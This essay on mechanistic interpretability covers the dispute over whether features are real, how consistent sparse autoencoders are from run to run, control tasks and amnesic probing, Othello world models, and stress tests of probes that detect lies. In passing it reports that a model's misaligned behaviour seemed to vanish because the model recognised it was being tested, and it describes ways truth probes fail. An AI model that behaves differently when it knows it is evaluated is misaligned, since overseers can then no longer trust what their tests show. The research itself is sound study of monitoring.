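A description can be short without being an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a compressed computer file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. The length of a description also depends on the terms one starts with. Dennett allowed that two patterns in the same data could both be real, for example if one is simpler and the other more accurate. Someone who takes this view can say that features exist and still deny that there is a single correct list of them.

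### The pragmatic turn

In late 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it no longer aimed to fully reverse-engineer networks. Instead it would work directly on safety problems and measure its progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tests that stand in for a larger goal. The team also recommended trying the simplest methods first.

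Its main example came from Anthropic's tests of the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero, but only because the model had become better at recognising tests. Researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the activations, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The subtraction worked without their having to show that the direction was one of the network's own variables.

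The DeepMind team also reconsidered its research on sparse autoencoders, which had taken up much of 2024. The team had made the autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately, but could not say what a given improvement meant. It learned more from practical tests. For example, its prediction that a classifier built from a few latents would perform better on unfamiliar data turned out to be largely false.

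This change was a decision about what to work on, though people could easily mistake it for instrumentalism. The team did not deny that features are real or rule out that more ambitious goals could succeed with time. Someone can believe in features and still think that looking for all of them is a poor use of a research budget. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is closer to philosophical instrumentalism, because it treats explanations as models for prediction and control and denies that a network has a single correct one. Even so, it holds that the network determines which explanation is best once researchers have fixed what they want to explain and how to measure error.

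Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which defends the goal of understanding networks fully. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious form of that goal was probably dead. By 2026 Simon and colleagues were describing the field as split into an ambitious camp and a pragmatic one. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that work that produces understanding loses out when researchers have to compete on benchmarks against methods that ignore a network's internals.

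Barez and colleagues report a 2026 finding that tools for reading activations predicted what models would do in altered situations no better than transcripts alone did. This is a reason to use transcripts for that task, but it is weak evidence against features being real. Molecules existed even when chemists could do most of their work without knowing Avogadro's number. Usefulness does not prove existence either. Astronomers made good predictions with Ptolemy's epicycles, which Votsis gives as an example of a concept that corresponds to nothing real.

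### What each position predicts

The positions lead us to expect different experimental results.

| Position | Expected result | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong feature hypothesis | A network works just as well when researchers replace its activations with sums of feature directions | The network uses information that no such sum captures |
| Mechanistic realism | Different methods find the same intermediate steps, and changing those steps has the predicted effects on new inputs | Incompatible algorithms keep passing the same tests, however rich the tests become |
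| Real patterns | A few short descriptions predict new activations well, and some may be equally good | No description much shorter than the weights predicts well |
| Instrumentalism | The best way to divide the network changes with the task | One division is best for nearly every task |

A sparse autoencoder produces finer or coarser features depending on the settings researchers choose. Williams and colleagues observe that people regard this as a fault because they assume there is one true set of features to find. An instrumentalist would expect this variation. A believer in real patterns could accept it too, provided that the fine features are subtypes of the coarse ones, as breeds are of dogs.

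Agreement between independent methods would be harder for an instrumentalist to explain, as the agreement on Avogadro's number was for Mach. But two methods that both assume features are sparse directions may agree because of that assumption. Their agreement is evidence about the network only if they could have disagreed and if they don't find the same features in an untrained network.

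## Sparse autoencoder features and whether independent extractions agree

Perrin's value for Avogadro's number persuaded people because physicists using other methods had reached nearly the same number. Interpretability researchers can try a similar check by training several sparse autoencoders on one network and comparing the features they find. Many features recur across the autoencoders, but many others don't, and the proportion depends on settings the researchers choose.

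### From activation to sparse code and back

Researchers run a network on a large body of text and record the activations at one layer, often hundreds of millions of them. They then train the autoencoder to rebuild each activation from a few of the directions in its dictionary.

Suppose the layer has two neurons and the dictionary has three latents, with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1. The encoder gives each latent a score by multiplying the activation by a set of weights. If those weights are the same as the directions and the activation is (3, 4), A scores 3, B scores 4, and C scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. The encoder then sets most of the scores to zero. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the k largest, so with k = 1 the sparse code is (0, 0, 5). The decoder multiplies each direction by its number in the code and adds the results, which gives 5 × (0.6,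 0.8) = (3, 4). The reconstruction is perfect here, but with real networks there is always some error.

In the older ReLU type there is no fixed k. The encoder keeps every positive score, and training discourages large codes by adjusting the weights and directions to reduce

loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × sum of the numbers in the code

where the researcher chooses λ. The activation (4, 4), for example, is exactly 1 × A + 5 × C. The error is then zero and the code adds up to 6. It is also roughly 5.6 × C, with a squared error of 0.64 and a code that adds up to 5.6. If λ is 1, the losses are 6 and 6.24, so the code with two latents is better. If λ is 4, they are 24 and 23.04, and the code with one latent is better. The number of features in the description therefore depends partly on λ, although the network has not changed.

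Researchers also choose the layer, the text and, most importantly, the size of the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) used dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents for the same layer of the language model GPT-2 small, where each activation vector has 768 numbers.

### Feature splitting and dictionaries of different sizes

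Suppose the activation is (5, 1) for text about spaniels and (5, −1) for text about terriers. An autoencoder with only one latent for dogs will learn the direction (1, 0) and rebuild both activations as (5, 0), with a squared error of 1 each. An autoencoder with two can split the dog latent into a spaniel latent and a terrier latent, each with its own direction. It then rebuilds both activations exactly, and the active latent has a value of about 5.1 each time.

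The larger dictionary could instead have kept the dog latent and added small corrections along (0, 1) and (0, −1). That description is also exact, but its loss is higher because each input needs two active latents and the code adds up to 6. A large dictionary may therefore have no latent for dogs in general, even if the network's next layer depends only on the first neuron and responds to all dogs in the same way.

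Researchers have observed splitting in real networks. A small autoencoder had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters, and a larger autoencoder had three, for letters, digits and encoded text. In a related problem called absorption, a latent for words that begin with L may fail to respond to "lion" because the dictionary also has a lion latent.

Realists can accept splitting as long as larger dictionaries only divide features into subtypes. Leask and colleagues tested whether that is all they do by inserting latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some latents improved the reconstruction, which meant the smaller dictionary had been missing information. Others made it worse because the smaller dictionary already contained their information, which was then represented twice. Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart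 in a dictionary of 768, including one for the phrase "make sure".

Some latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several latents in a smaller one, as a latent for blue squares would resemble the latents for "blue" and "square". To study these combinations, the researchers trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary. It broke the latent for Albert Einstein into parts that responded to scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The parts of the latent for the Android operating system included ones for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

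The Einstein result is only weak evidence against realism. Water molecules are real although they consist of atoms, and a network could have a real Einstein feature whose direction lies near those for science and Germany. The parts accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation among the directions. A more serious problem for realists is that no dictionary size looks like the right one, because small dictionaries leave things out and large ones combine things that small ones keep separate. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to choose whatever size suits the task, but are uncertain whether a network has a canonical set of features.

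### Runs that differ only in their starting point

An autoencoder's training starts from random numbers set by a value called the seed. If autoencoders recover a network's own features, changing the seed should make little difference to which features they find.

To compare two dictionaries, researchers use cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for directions at right angles. A and C in the example above have a similarity of 0.6. Many studies count two latents as the same if their similarity is at least 0.7, which means an angle of about 45 degrees or less. Such a match is unlikely to happen by chance in a space with hundreds of dimensions, because nearly all pairs of directions there are almost at right angles. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, rotated one of two dictionaries at random and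 found that no latent then had a match at 0.7.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. They counted a latent as shared if both its encoder weights and its direction matched those of the same latent in the other run. With about 131,000 latents on the language model Llama 3 8B, the two runs shared only 30 per cent. With about 33,000 latents on the much smaller Pythia-160M, they shared 42 per cent. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical run appeared in no other run. Some of these unshared latents were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose concluded that the set of latents an autoencoder learns is a "pragmatically useful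 decomposition" and not a list of the features a model truly uses.

Agreement between two autoencoder runs is an easier test than the one molecules passed. Perrin's thirteen methods of finding N relied on different phenomena and partly on different theories, whereas two runs of an autoencoder share their method, their data and all their assumptions. A second run is more like repeating one of Perrin's experiments with a new batch of resin grains. Agreement between runs would be weaker evidence than agreement on N, and disagreement is harder to excuse.

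Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers can do much better than 30 per cent. Their score, PW-MCC, pairs each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other so as to make the total similarity as large as possible, then takes the average:

PW-MCC = (sum of the similarities of the paired latents, ignoring signs) ÷ (number of pairs)

With TopK autoencoders of 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M, the score was about 0.80. Agreement was highest among the latents that activated most often, with an average similarity of 0.96 for the most active group and 0.51 for the least active. A language model also rated the similarity of written descriptions of paired latents on a scale of 1 to 10. The most similar pairs averaged 8.3 and the least similar 1.7.

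The score of 0.80 is the average similarity between paired latents, not the share of latents that the runs had in common. If one dictionary contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the other contains (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), the best pairing gives two similarities of 0.8, so the score is 0.8 although the dictionaries have no direction in common. In Song and colleagues' data most pairs were well matched, with about 83 per cent above a similarity of 0.58. But they had searched for the settings that gave the highest score, so 0.80 is close to the best they could achieve. Paulo and Belrose used fairly standard settings and larger dictionaries.

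The studies' results also differ on which type of autoencoder is more consistent. Song and colleagues got higher scores from TopK than from ReLU, and Paulo and Belrose found the reverse. One possible reason is that Song and colleagues' ReLU dictionaries contained many latents that rarely activated, which lowered the average score.

### Which latents recur

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a latent as stable if it reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and as unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 per cent. About 52 per cent were stable and 10 per cent unstable. Deleting stable latents damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-word predictions far more than deleting four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents tended to respond to punctuation and fragments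 of words, and the stable ones to phrases and grammatical roles.

Matches between runs also seem genuine. Lim and colleagues found that matched latents responded to the same words, with a typical correlation of 0.90. The second-best match had a correlation close to zero.

Unstable latents also have some structure. Two runs can find different directions within the same plane, just as (1, 1) and (1, −1) span the same plane as (1, 0) and (0, 1). To test whether this could produce the pattern in GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable latents of one run lay in much the same region of activation space as those of another. A realist could believe in such a region without believing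 that any particular set of directions in it is the network's own. But this is a modest claim, because the regions took up around 60 per cent of the available dimensions.

Some evidence also points to agreement between different networks. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Lan and others that dictionaries for different language models span similar spaces. Lim and colleagues used six measurements from a single run, such as how close a latent's neighbours are, to predict whether the latent would recur. A formula they fitted to the small model Pythia-70M worked almost as well on larger Pythia models and somewhat less well on GPT-2. This suggests that the same factors make a latent stable in all of these models, though it does not mean that the models share latents.

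Agreement between runs can still depend on the settings. On Pythia-70M, Lim and colleagues found that 64 per cent of latents were stable when 64 were active at a time, 56 per cent when 128 were, and 3 per cent when 256 were. In *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies autoencoders to small networks that solve physics equations, matched latents from different runs had an average similarity of only about 0.35.

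The amount of training data also matters. Ghosh and colleagues compared autoencoders for the model Gemma-2-2B with a reference version trained on 500 million activations. Those trained on 5 million reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference did, but only 2 per cent of their latents closely matched its latents. With 50 million, 29 per cent did. They also show that two dictionaries must converge if they have the same training objective and enough data, training finds the best solution, and only one set of features gives that solution. Runs may disagree because any one of these conditions fails. Disagreement caused by a failure of training would not be evidence about whether the network has features of its own.

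More training alone does not seem to make every latent stable. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, the proportion of unstable latents levelled off at about 8 per cent even after 10 billion activations.

High agreement isn't enough either. A method that listed the network's neurons would give the same list every time, but that wouldn't make neurons the right units. Agreement can also have a trivial cause. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had used the same random seed for every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, its public collection. They suspect this helps explain why other researchers had been able to match latents from neighbouring layers.

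### Recovering features that researchers planted

In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) make a theoretical case for expecting autoencoders to find real features. They assume that hidden variables, such as the presence of an elephant, generate the data. Under certain conditions, a network that learns to classify the data well must then represent these variables as directions, which may overlap. If only a few variables are active at a time, a good enough method can recover the directions uniquely, apart from their order. As an illustration, they added a vision network's activation for a picture of an elephant to its activation for a picture of a pink ball, and the sum resembled the activation for a picture of both. They acknowledge that the assumption about hidden variables is controversial.

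Song and colleagues use a related theorem, according to which enough data can determine a dictionary uniquely. The number of examples in the theorem is

k × (number of ways to choose k latents from the dictionary)²

With 16 latents and 3 active, there are 560 possible sets of active latents, so the number of examples is 3 × 560² = 940,800. With 16,384 latents and 3 active, it is about 1.6 × 10²⁴. Less data may be enough in practice. In an experiment with 16 planted features and only 50,000 examples, TopK autoencoders recovered the features with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for ReLU autoencoders.

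Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set a harder problem. They generated artificial activations, each a list of 100 numbers, by combining about 20 of 3,200 random directions. They trained four modern types of autoencoder on these activations and gave each the correct dictionary size and number of active latents. Nobody knows either number for a real network.

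When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three types (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered almost none. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200 with a similarity above 0.8, yet the three types still explained about 67 per cent of the variance in the activations. (Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average.)

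Korznikov and colleagues then made some features thousands of times more common than others, as seems to be the case in language. All four types of autoencoder now explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43 per cent of the features, and the other three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, finding the most common features and missing nearly all the rest. The most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all appearances in this data, which helps to explain how the reconstruction could be so good. A good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

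People often cite this experiment as a reason to doubt that features are real, but it also weakens one argument against them. The researchers had put the 3,200 features there themselves, yet three of the four autoencoders missed more than nine-tenths of them. So poor results from autoencoders on a real network don't show that it has no features. Victor Henri's film of Brownian motion likewise gave distances of the wrong size, even though molecules exist.

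Song and colleagues' artificial data also shows that runs can disagree even when each has found nearly all the features. A dictionary with 160 latents for 80 planted features recovered the features well, with a score of 0.95, but the score between runs was only 0.77 because the spare latents settled in different places each time. A realist who blames the disagreement on the instrument still needs other evidence that the features exist. In this case, the researchers knew the features existed because they had planted them.

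### Autoencoders with random parts

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so researchers judge autoencoders by indirect tests. Korznikov and colleagues asked whether an autoencoder could pass these tests without learning the right directions. They trained ordinary autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3 8B, along with versions in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values. One version froze its dictionary of directions. Another froze the encoder weights, which largely determined before training which inputs would activate each latent. In a third, called soft-frozen, each direction could move but had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point.

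One test measured how accurately the single best latent could pick out texts with some property, such as positive product reviews, where guessing would score 0.5. Another tested edits. The researchers replaced latent values for "Paris" with values for "Tokyo", hoping that the model would place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. For BatchTopK autoencoders on one layer of Gemma, Korznikov and colleagues report these averages:

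| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Picking out a property | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

They also asked a language model to describe latents and predict from each description which texts would activate the latent. The predictions were right 90 per cent of the time for the trained version and 88 per cent for the soft-frozen one. Latents in the partly random versions had sensible descriptions, such as words for kindness and other good human qualities.

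Korznikov and colleagues say that their baselines "match" trained autoencoders. The best baseline on each test does, but no single baseline matches them on every test. Across the models and layers studied, trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and were significantly better at picking out properties in 21 of 30 and at editing in 20 of 30.

The soft-frozen version also leaves plenty of room for learning, so it is less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can be 0.8 times that starting direction plus 0.6 times any direction at right angles to it, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. It can therefore have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any feature. The versions with wholly random parts are a cleaner comparison. They did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing but came surprisingly close at picking out properties,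 perhaps because some of the 73,728 latents will line up with almost any property by chance.

The results therefore cast more doubt on the tests than on the autoencoders. Korznikov and colleagues likewise describe their work as a critique of evaluation methods rather than a judgment on autoencoders.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the network rather than the autoencoder. They compared Pythia language models with copies that had random weights and so could not predict text. In many cases, especially with the larger models, descriptions of latents were about as accurate for the random copies as for the trained models.

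A likely reason is that a random network preserves some of the structure of its input. The word "lion" produces a similar activation wherever it appears, so a latent can respond to it reliably even if the network has learned nothing about lions. At every depth, the latents of random networks mostly responded to one or a few words, whereas latents in the later layers of trained networks were less tied to particular words. Heap and colleagues' results are therefore consistent with trained networks learning features, but a clear description of a latent isn't evidence that the network learned a feature.

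Latents may reflect the text used to train the autoencoder rather than features of the network. *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features …* gives the hypothetical example of a model that has never seen Wikipedia. If researchers trained an autoencoder on the model's activations for text that included Wikipedia articles, the dictionary would probably contain a latent for Wikipedia's citation style, even though nothing in the model's training would have led it to develop such a feature.

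Agreement between runs distinguishes a trained network from a random one better than accurate descriptions do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the large group of stable latents nearly disappeared, although many latents still had accurate descriptions. The text alone was therefore not enough to make latents recur. This is some of the best evidence that dictionaries capture something a network has learned, since a method that imposed its own features on any data should have been just as consistent on the random network. It does not show that the trained GPT-2 uses the stable latents individually in its calculations, because training could also have produced clusters of activations that the network handles in some other way.

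### Looking for a natural number of features

Perrin's value for Avogadro's number did not depend on how much resin he used. The size of an autoencoder's dictionary can't provide the same kind of evidence that features are real, because researchers choose it before training.

They might instead look for the size at which a bigger dictionary stops helping. In Leask and colleagues' eight dictionaries for GPT-2, the average squared error fell from 2.72 with 768 latents to 1.14 with 98,304. Each doubling helped less than the one before, but the last still reduced the error by about 6 per cent, so the improvement never stopped within that range.

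One could also count only the latents that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues' percentages for GPT-2 imply about 10,100 stable latents when 32 are active at a time, 8,200 when 80 are active, and 13,300 for one ReLU autoencoder. These counts are fairly close, but none could have exceeded 16,384, the number of latents in each dictionary. For Pythia-70M, Lim and colleagues' percentages imply about 5,300, 4,600 and 280 at their three settings. The lowest count may reflect failed training, since nearly four-fifths of the latents at that setting were hardly ever active.

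A more promising approach is to vary the dictionary size for a real network and look for a peak in agreement between runs. In Song and colleagues' artificial data, agreement was highest when the dictionary had as many latents as there were planted features, and lower when it had more or fewer. Results so far do not point to a peak for real networks. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement fell as dictionaries grew, which might mean that the dictionaries were already too large. But Leask and colleagues found that larger dictionaries kept adding information that smaller ones lacked, which suggests that the dictionaries were too small.

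Both could be true if some features are much more common than others. Song and colleagues found that, on artificial data of this kind, a dictionary devotes a disproportionate share of its latents to common features and too few to rare ones. It can then be too large for some features and too small for others. Counting a network's features may then be like counting the words in English. The words are real, but the count depends on how rare a word can be and still be included.

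Even if autoencoders gave a stable count of features, that count would still need support from a different kind of evidence, because every number here depends on the assumption that activations are sums of a few directions. The case for atoms had such support, since Perrin's colleagues could count helium atoms without assuming anything about grains of resin.

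## Probes and the difference between readable and used information

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder first and work out what its latents stand for afterwards. With a probe, they first choose a property, such as whether a word is a noun, and then train the probe to detect it. Probes are often very accurate. But activations can contain information that has no effect on the output, so an accurate probe does not prove that the network uses the property.

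### How a linear probe works

To train a probe, researchers run the network on examples whose correct labels they know, and record the activations at one layer. For a layer of two neurons with values a₁ and a₂, a linear probe calculates

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + b

and answers "yes" if the score is above 0. Training adjusts w₁, w₂ and b to reduce the probe's mistakes and leaves the network unchanged. Researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on new examples and compare it with an easy guess. If 59 per cent of the examples have the same label, someone who always gives that label will be right 59 per cent of the time.

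Suppose a network sorts film reviews into positive and negative. Its first neuron computes the number of favourable words minus the number of unfavourable ones, and its second computes the length of the review in hundreds of words. The next layer outputs "positive" if the first value is above 0 and ignores the second. Four reviews give the activations (3, 1), (2, 2), (−2, 5) and (−3, 6). A probe that labels a review "long" when the second activation is above 3.5 separates the long reviews from the short ones perfectly, but changing (3, 1) to (3, 6) would not change the network's output. Barez and colleagues note that such unused information may be left over from earlier processing.

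The two positive reviews here are also the short ones, so a probe with the score 3.5 − a₂ would identify the positive reviews in this set perfectly but fail on a short negative one.

### Control tasks

A probe may be accurate because it has learned the task for itself, with little help from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels at random, so that "cat" might always have label 17 and "ran" always label 3. The labels mean nothing, and a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They then calculated

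selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The real task was to name each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The nonlinear probe could memorise almost anything, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Control tasks can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

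*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks reward memorising alone. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label, so a probe can succeed by memorising the label for each word. The objection is fair, because a probe that is bad at memorising might still be good at working out parts of speech from context. Even a highly selective probe does not show whether the network uses the information the probe reads.

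### Removing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use by erasing a property and checking whether the network's behaviour changed. If h is the activation and w is the list of the probe's weights, the erased activation is

h − [(h·w) ÷ (w·w)] × w

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The length probe for film reviews has the weights (0, 1), so (−3, 6) becomes (−3, 0). The output stays the same, which is what we would expect if the network does not use length. In a real network, a new probe can often read the property from the directions that remain. Elazar and colleagues therefore kept training probes and removing their directions until no linear probe did better than guessing.

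They applied this to BERT, a language model that predicts words in a sentence. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase 85 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for guessing. Yet erasing this information barely changed the accuracy of BERT's word predictions, which went from 94.0 to 94.2 per cent. Erasing detailed parts of speech, by contrast, cut accuracy from 94.1 to 12.3 per cent. Accuracy started this high because BERT could see the words it was predicting. When the researchers hid those words, erasing the information about phrases lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.9 per cent.

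The second result exaggerates how much BERT depends on parts of speech. The procedure had removed 585 directions, and removing 585 random ones cut accuracy to 56.5 per cent. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and found that random removal did even more damage than erasing parts of speech. They then tried a gentler method, which removes one direction for each of the 45 parts of speech, based on the differences between average activations. Accuracy fell to 65.4 per cent, compared with 93.9 after removing 45 random directions, so BERT does seem to use parts of speech.

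A negative result is harder to interpret, because the network may have another copy of the information or another route to the same output.

### The board inside an Othello network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and discs trapped between two of the opponent's change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only lists of moves such as "E3", without the rules or a picture of the board, and learned to predict legal next moves. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. A second network, trained without any games that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible, did nearly as well when tested on games that included them, so memorised games could not explain its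 accuracy.

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20 per cent of squares, not much better than the 27 per cent on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes misclassified as few as 1.7 per cent, compared with at least 25 per cent on the untrained network. The untrained network served as a check because a nonlinear probe might have worked out the board from the moves by itself. The researchers concluded that the trained network's representation of the board was nonlinear "in an essential way".

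To test whether the network used this information, they adjusted its activations until the probe's output showed one disc in the opposite colour. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 mistakes per position, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. On boards that no legal game could produce, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

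Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network with different labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "theirs" if it belonged to the opponent.

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0 |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7 |
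| Linear | Mine, theirs, empty | 99.6 |

Guessing the most common state of each square at each stage of the game would score 61.8 per cent.

A little algebra explains why the labels matter so much. Let "owner" be 1 for my disc and −1 for theirs, let "turn" be 1 when Black is the current player and −1 when White is, and let "colour" be 1 for black and −1 for white. Then

colour = owner × turn

Suppose the activations contain owner and turn as separate directions, each with the value +1 or −1. A linear probe for colour can only calculate a score of the form p × owner + q × turn + r, which must be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. A disc is black if it is the current player's on Black's turn or the opponent's on White's turn, and the scores for these two cases add up to 2r. The scores for the two white cases also add up to 2r. No linear probe can get all four cases right,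 because 2r would have to be both positive and negative. A nonlinear probe can get them right by multiplying owner by turn.

This also explains the 75 per cent. About 53 per cent of squares are empty on average, so a probe that classified every empty square correctly but did no better than chance on the colour of the discs would score about 53 + 47/2 = 76.5 per cent.

### Discovery or a better fit

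Both descriptions of the board are correct, since anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate "mine" and "theirs" into black and white. A sceptic could add that researchers tried a second set of labels only after the first had failed, and might have kept trying new ones until something worked. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions". They imagine a network that calculates gravity, in which one neuron's value is the squared distance between two objects. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law.

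Nanda and colleagues flipped a disc by adding a single direction to the activations, which left 0.10 mistakes per position, while the older nonlinear method left 0.12. Both results are good evidence that the network uses information about the board, but they do not show which labels are better.

There are better reasons to prefer "mine" and "theirs". The network's layers first take weighted sums of activations, as a linear probe does, so a later layer can read ownership directly but would need an extra step to work out colour. It also doesn't need colour, because, as *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out, whether a move is legal depends only on which discs are the player's own. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads, the parts of the network that bring in information from earlier moves, that drew only on the current player's moves or only on the opponent's.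 This separate observation supports the new labels, though it could have counted against them.

So the relabelling looks more like a discovery than a convenient fit. But it picked out ownership rather than colour, without picking out a unique set of directions. Linear probes would work just as well if we replaced "mine" and "theirs" with "occupied" and "mine minus theirs".

The network also does not seem to need the whole board for every prediction. From about the middle of the game, it often arrives at the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than probes can first read the full board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it also has simpler methods for late positions, when most empty squares are legal moves. It still uses the board in those positions, because flipping discs late in the game changed its predictions as expected.

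### Probes for truth and lies

Othello researchers can check a probe against the exact position on the board. A lie detector for language models is harder to build because the true and false answers in the training data usually differ in other ways too. Researchers score these probes by the chance that a randomly chosen true answer ranks above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything lower means the probe tends to get the order backwards.

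von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, told language models to play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They compared the resulting false answers with true answers from the same models acting as ordinary assistants. On Llama 3.3 70B, most of the existing probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer came after an instruction to play a character and no true answer did, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. When the researchers put both kinds of answer after the same instruction, one probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438 and another from 0.901 to 0.328. A third hardly changed, going from 0.906 to 0.901.

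Another test separated truth from following instructions. For example, the researchers asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets and compared "(13)", which has the correct sum but the wrong brackets, with "[11]", which has the correct brackets but the wrong sum. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4, and the exception had ranked answers backwards in other tests. Most of the probes had apparently learned to associate following instructions with truth.

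The researchers then trained a new probe on data that included questions where the model was instructed to answer falsely. It scored 1.000 on the obedience test, which is unsurprising because they had designed the training data for that problem. Its score of 0.976 on the characters is more impressive because its training data included no such characters. The older probes had therefore failed even though information about truth was readable. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a similar case, in which some probes scored near zero but probes trained on more varied contexts scored 1.000.

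Information about truth can be readable without being used. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on factual statements did little better than chance at detecting lies that flatter the user. A probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lies they studied worked well on every kind. But when they pushed a smaller model's activations along a similar general truth direction, its preference for correct answers fell slightly, whereas pushing along most directions for particular kinds of truth raised it. The model may not use the general direction, although the test included only factual questions, which probably favoured the narrower directions.

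### Probe evidence on its own

Perrin's experiments could have given almost any value for the number of molecules in a mole, but researchers who train a probe supply the right answers and adjust the weights to make the probe reproduce them. Training can still fail, as it did for linear probes of black and white. When it succeeds, it shows only that one chosen property is readable, and untested properties might be just as readable. Researchers take a greater risk of being wrong when they apply a trained probe to a new kind of data without further adjustment, or use it to predict the effect of an intervention. For example, flipping a disc on an impossible Othello board should produce a particular list of legal moves, and the network could easily have produced a different one.

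An accurate probe shows only that a classifier of its type can read the property from that layer, on data similar to its training data. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* gives the example of a model that refuses some requests. If a probe predicts the refusals, researchers can say that refusal is readable from the layer, but not that the layer computes it. An inaccurate probe shows even less, because the layer may contain the information in a form the probe cannot read.

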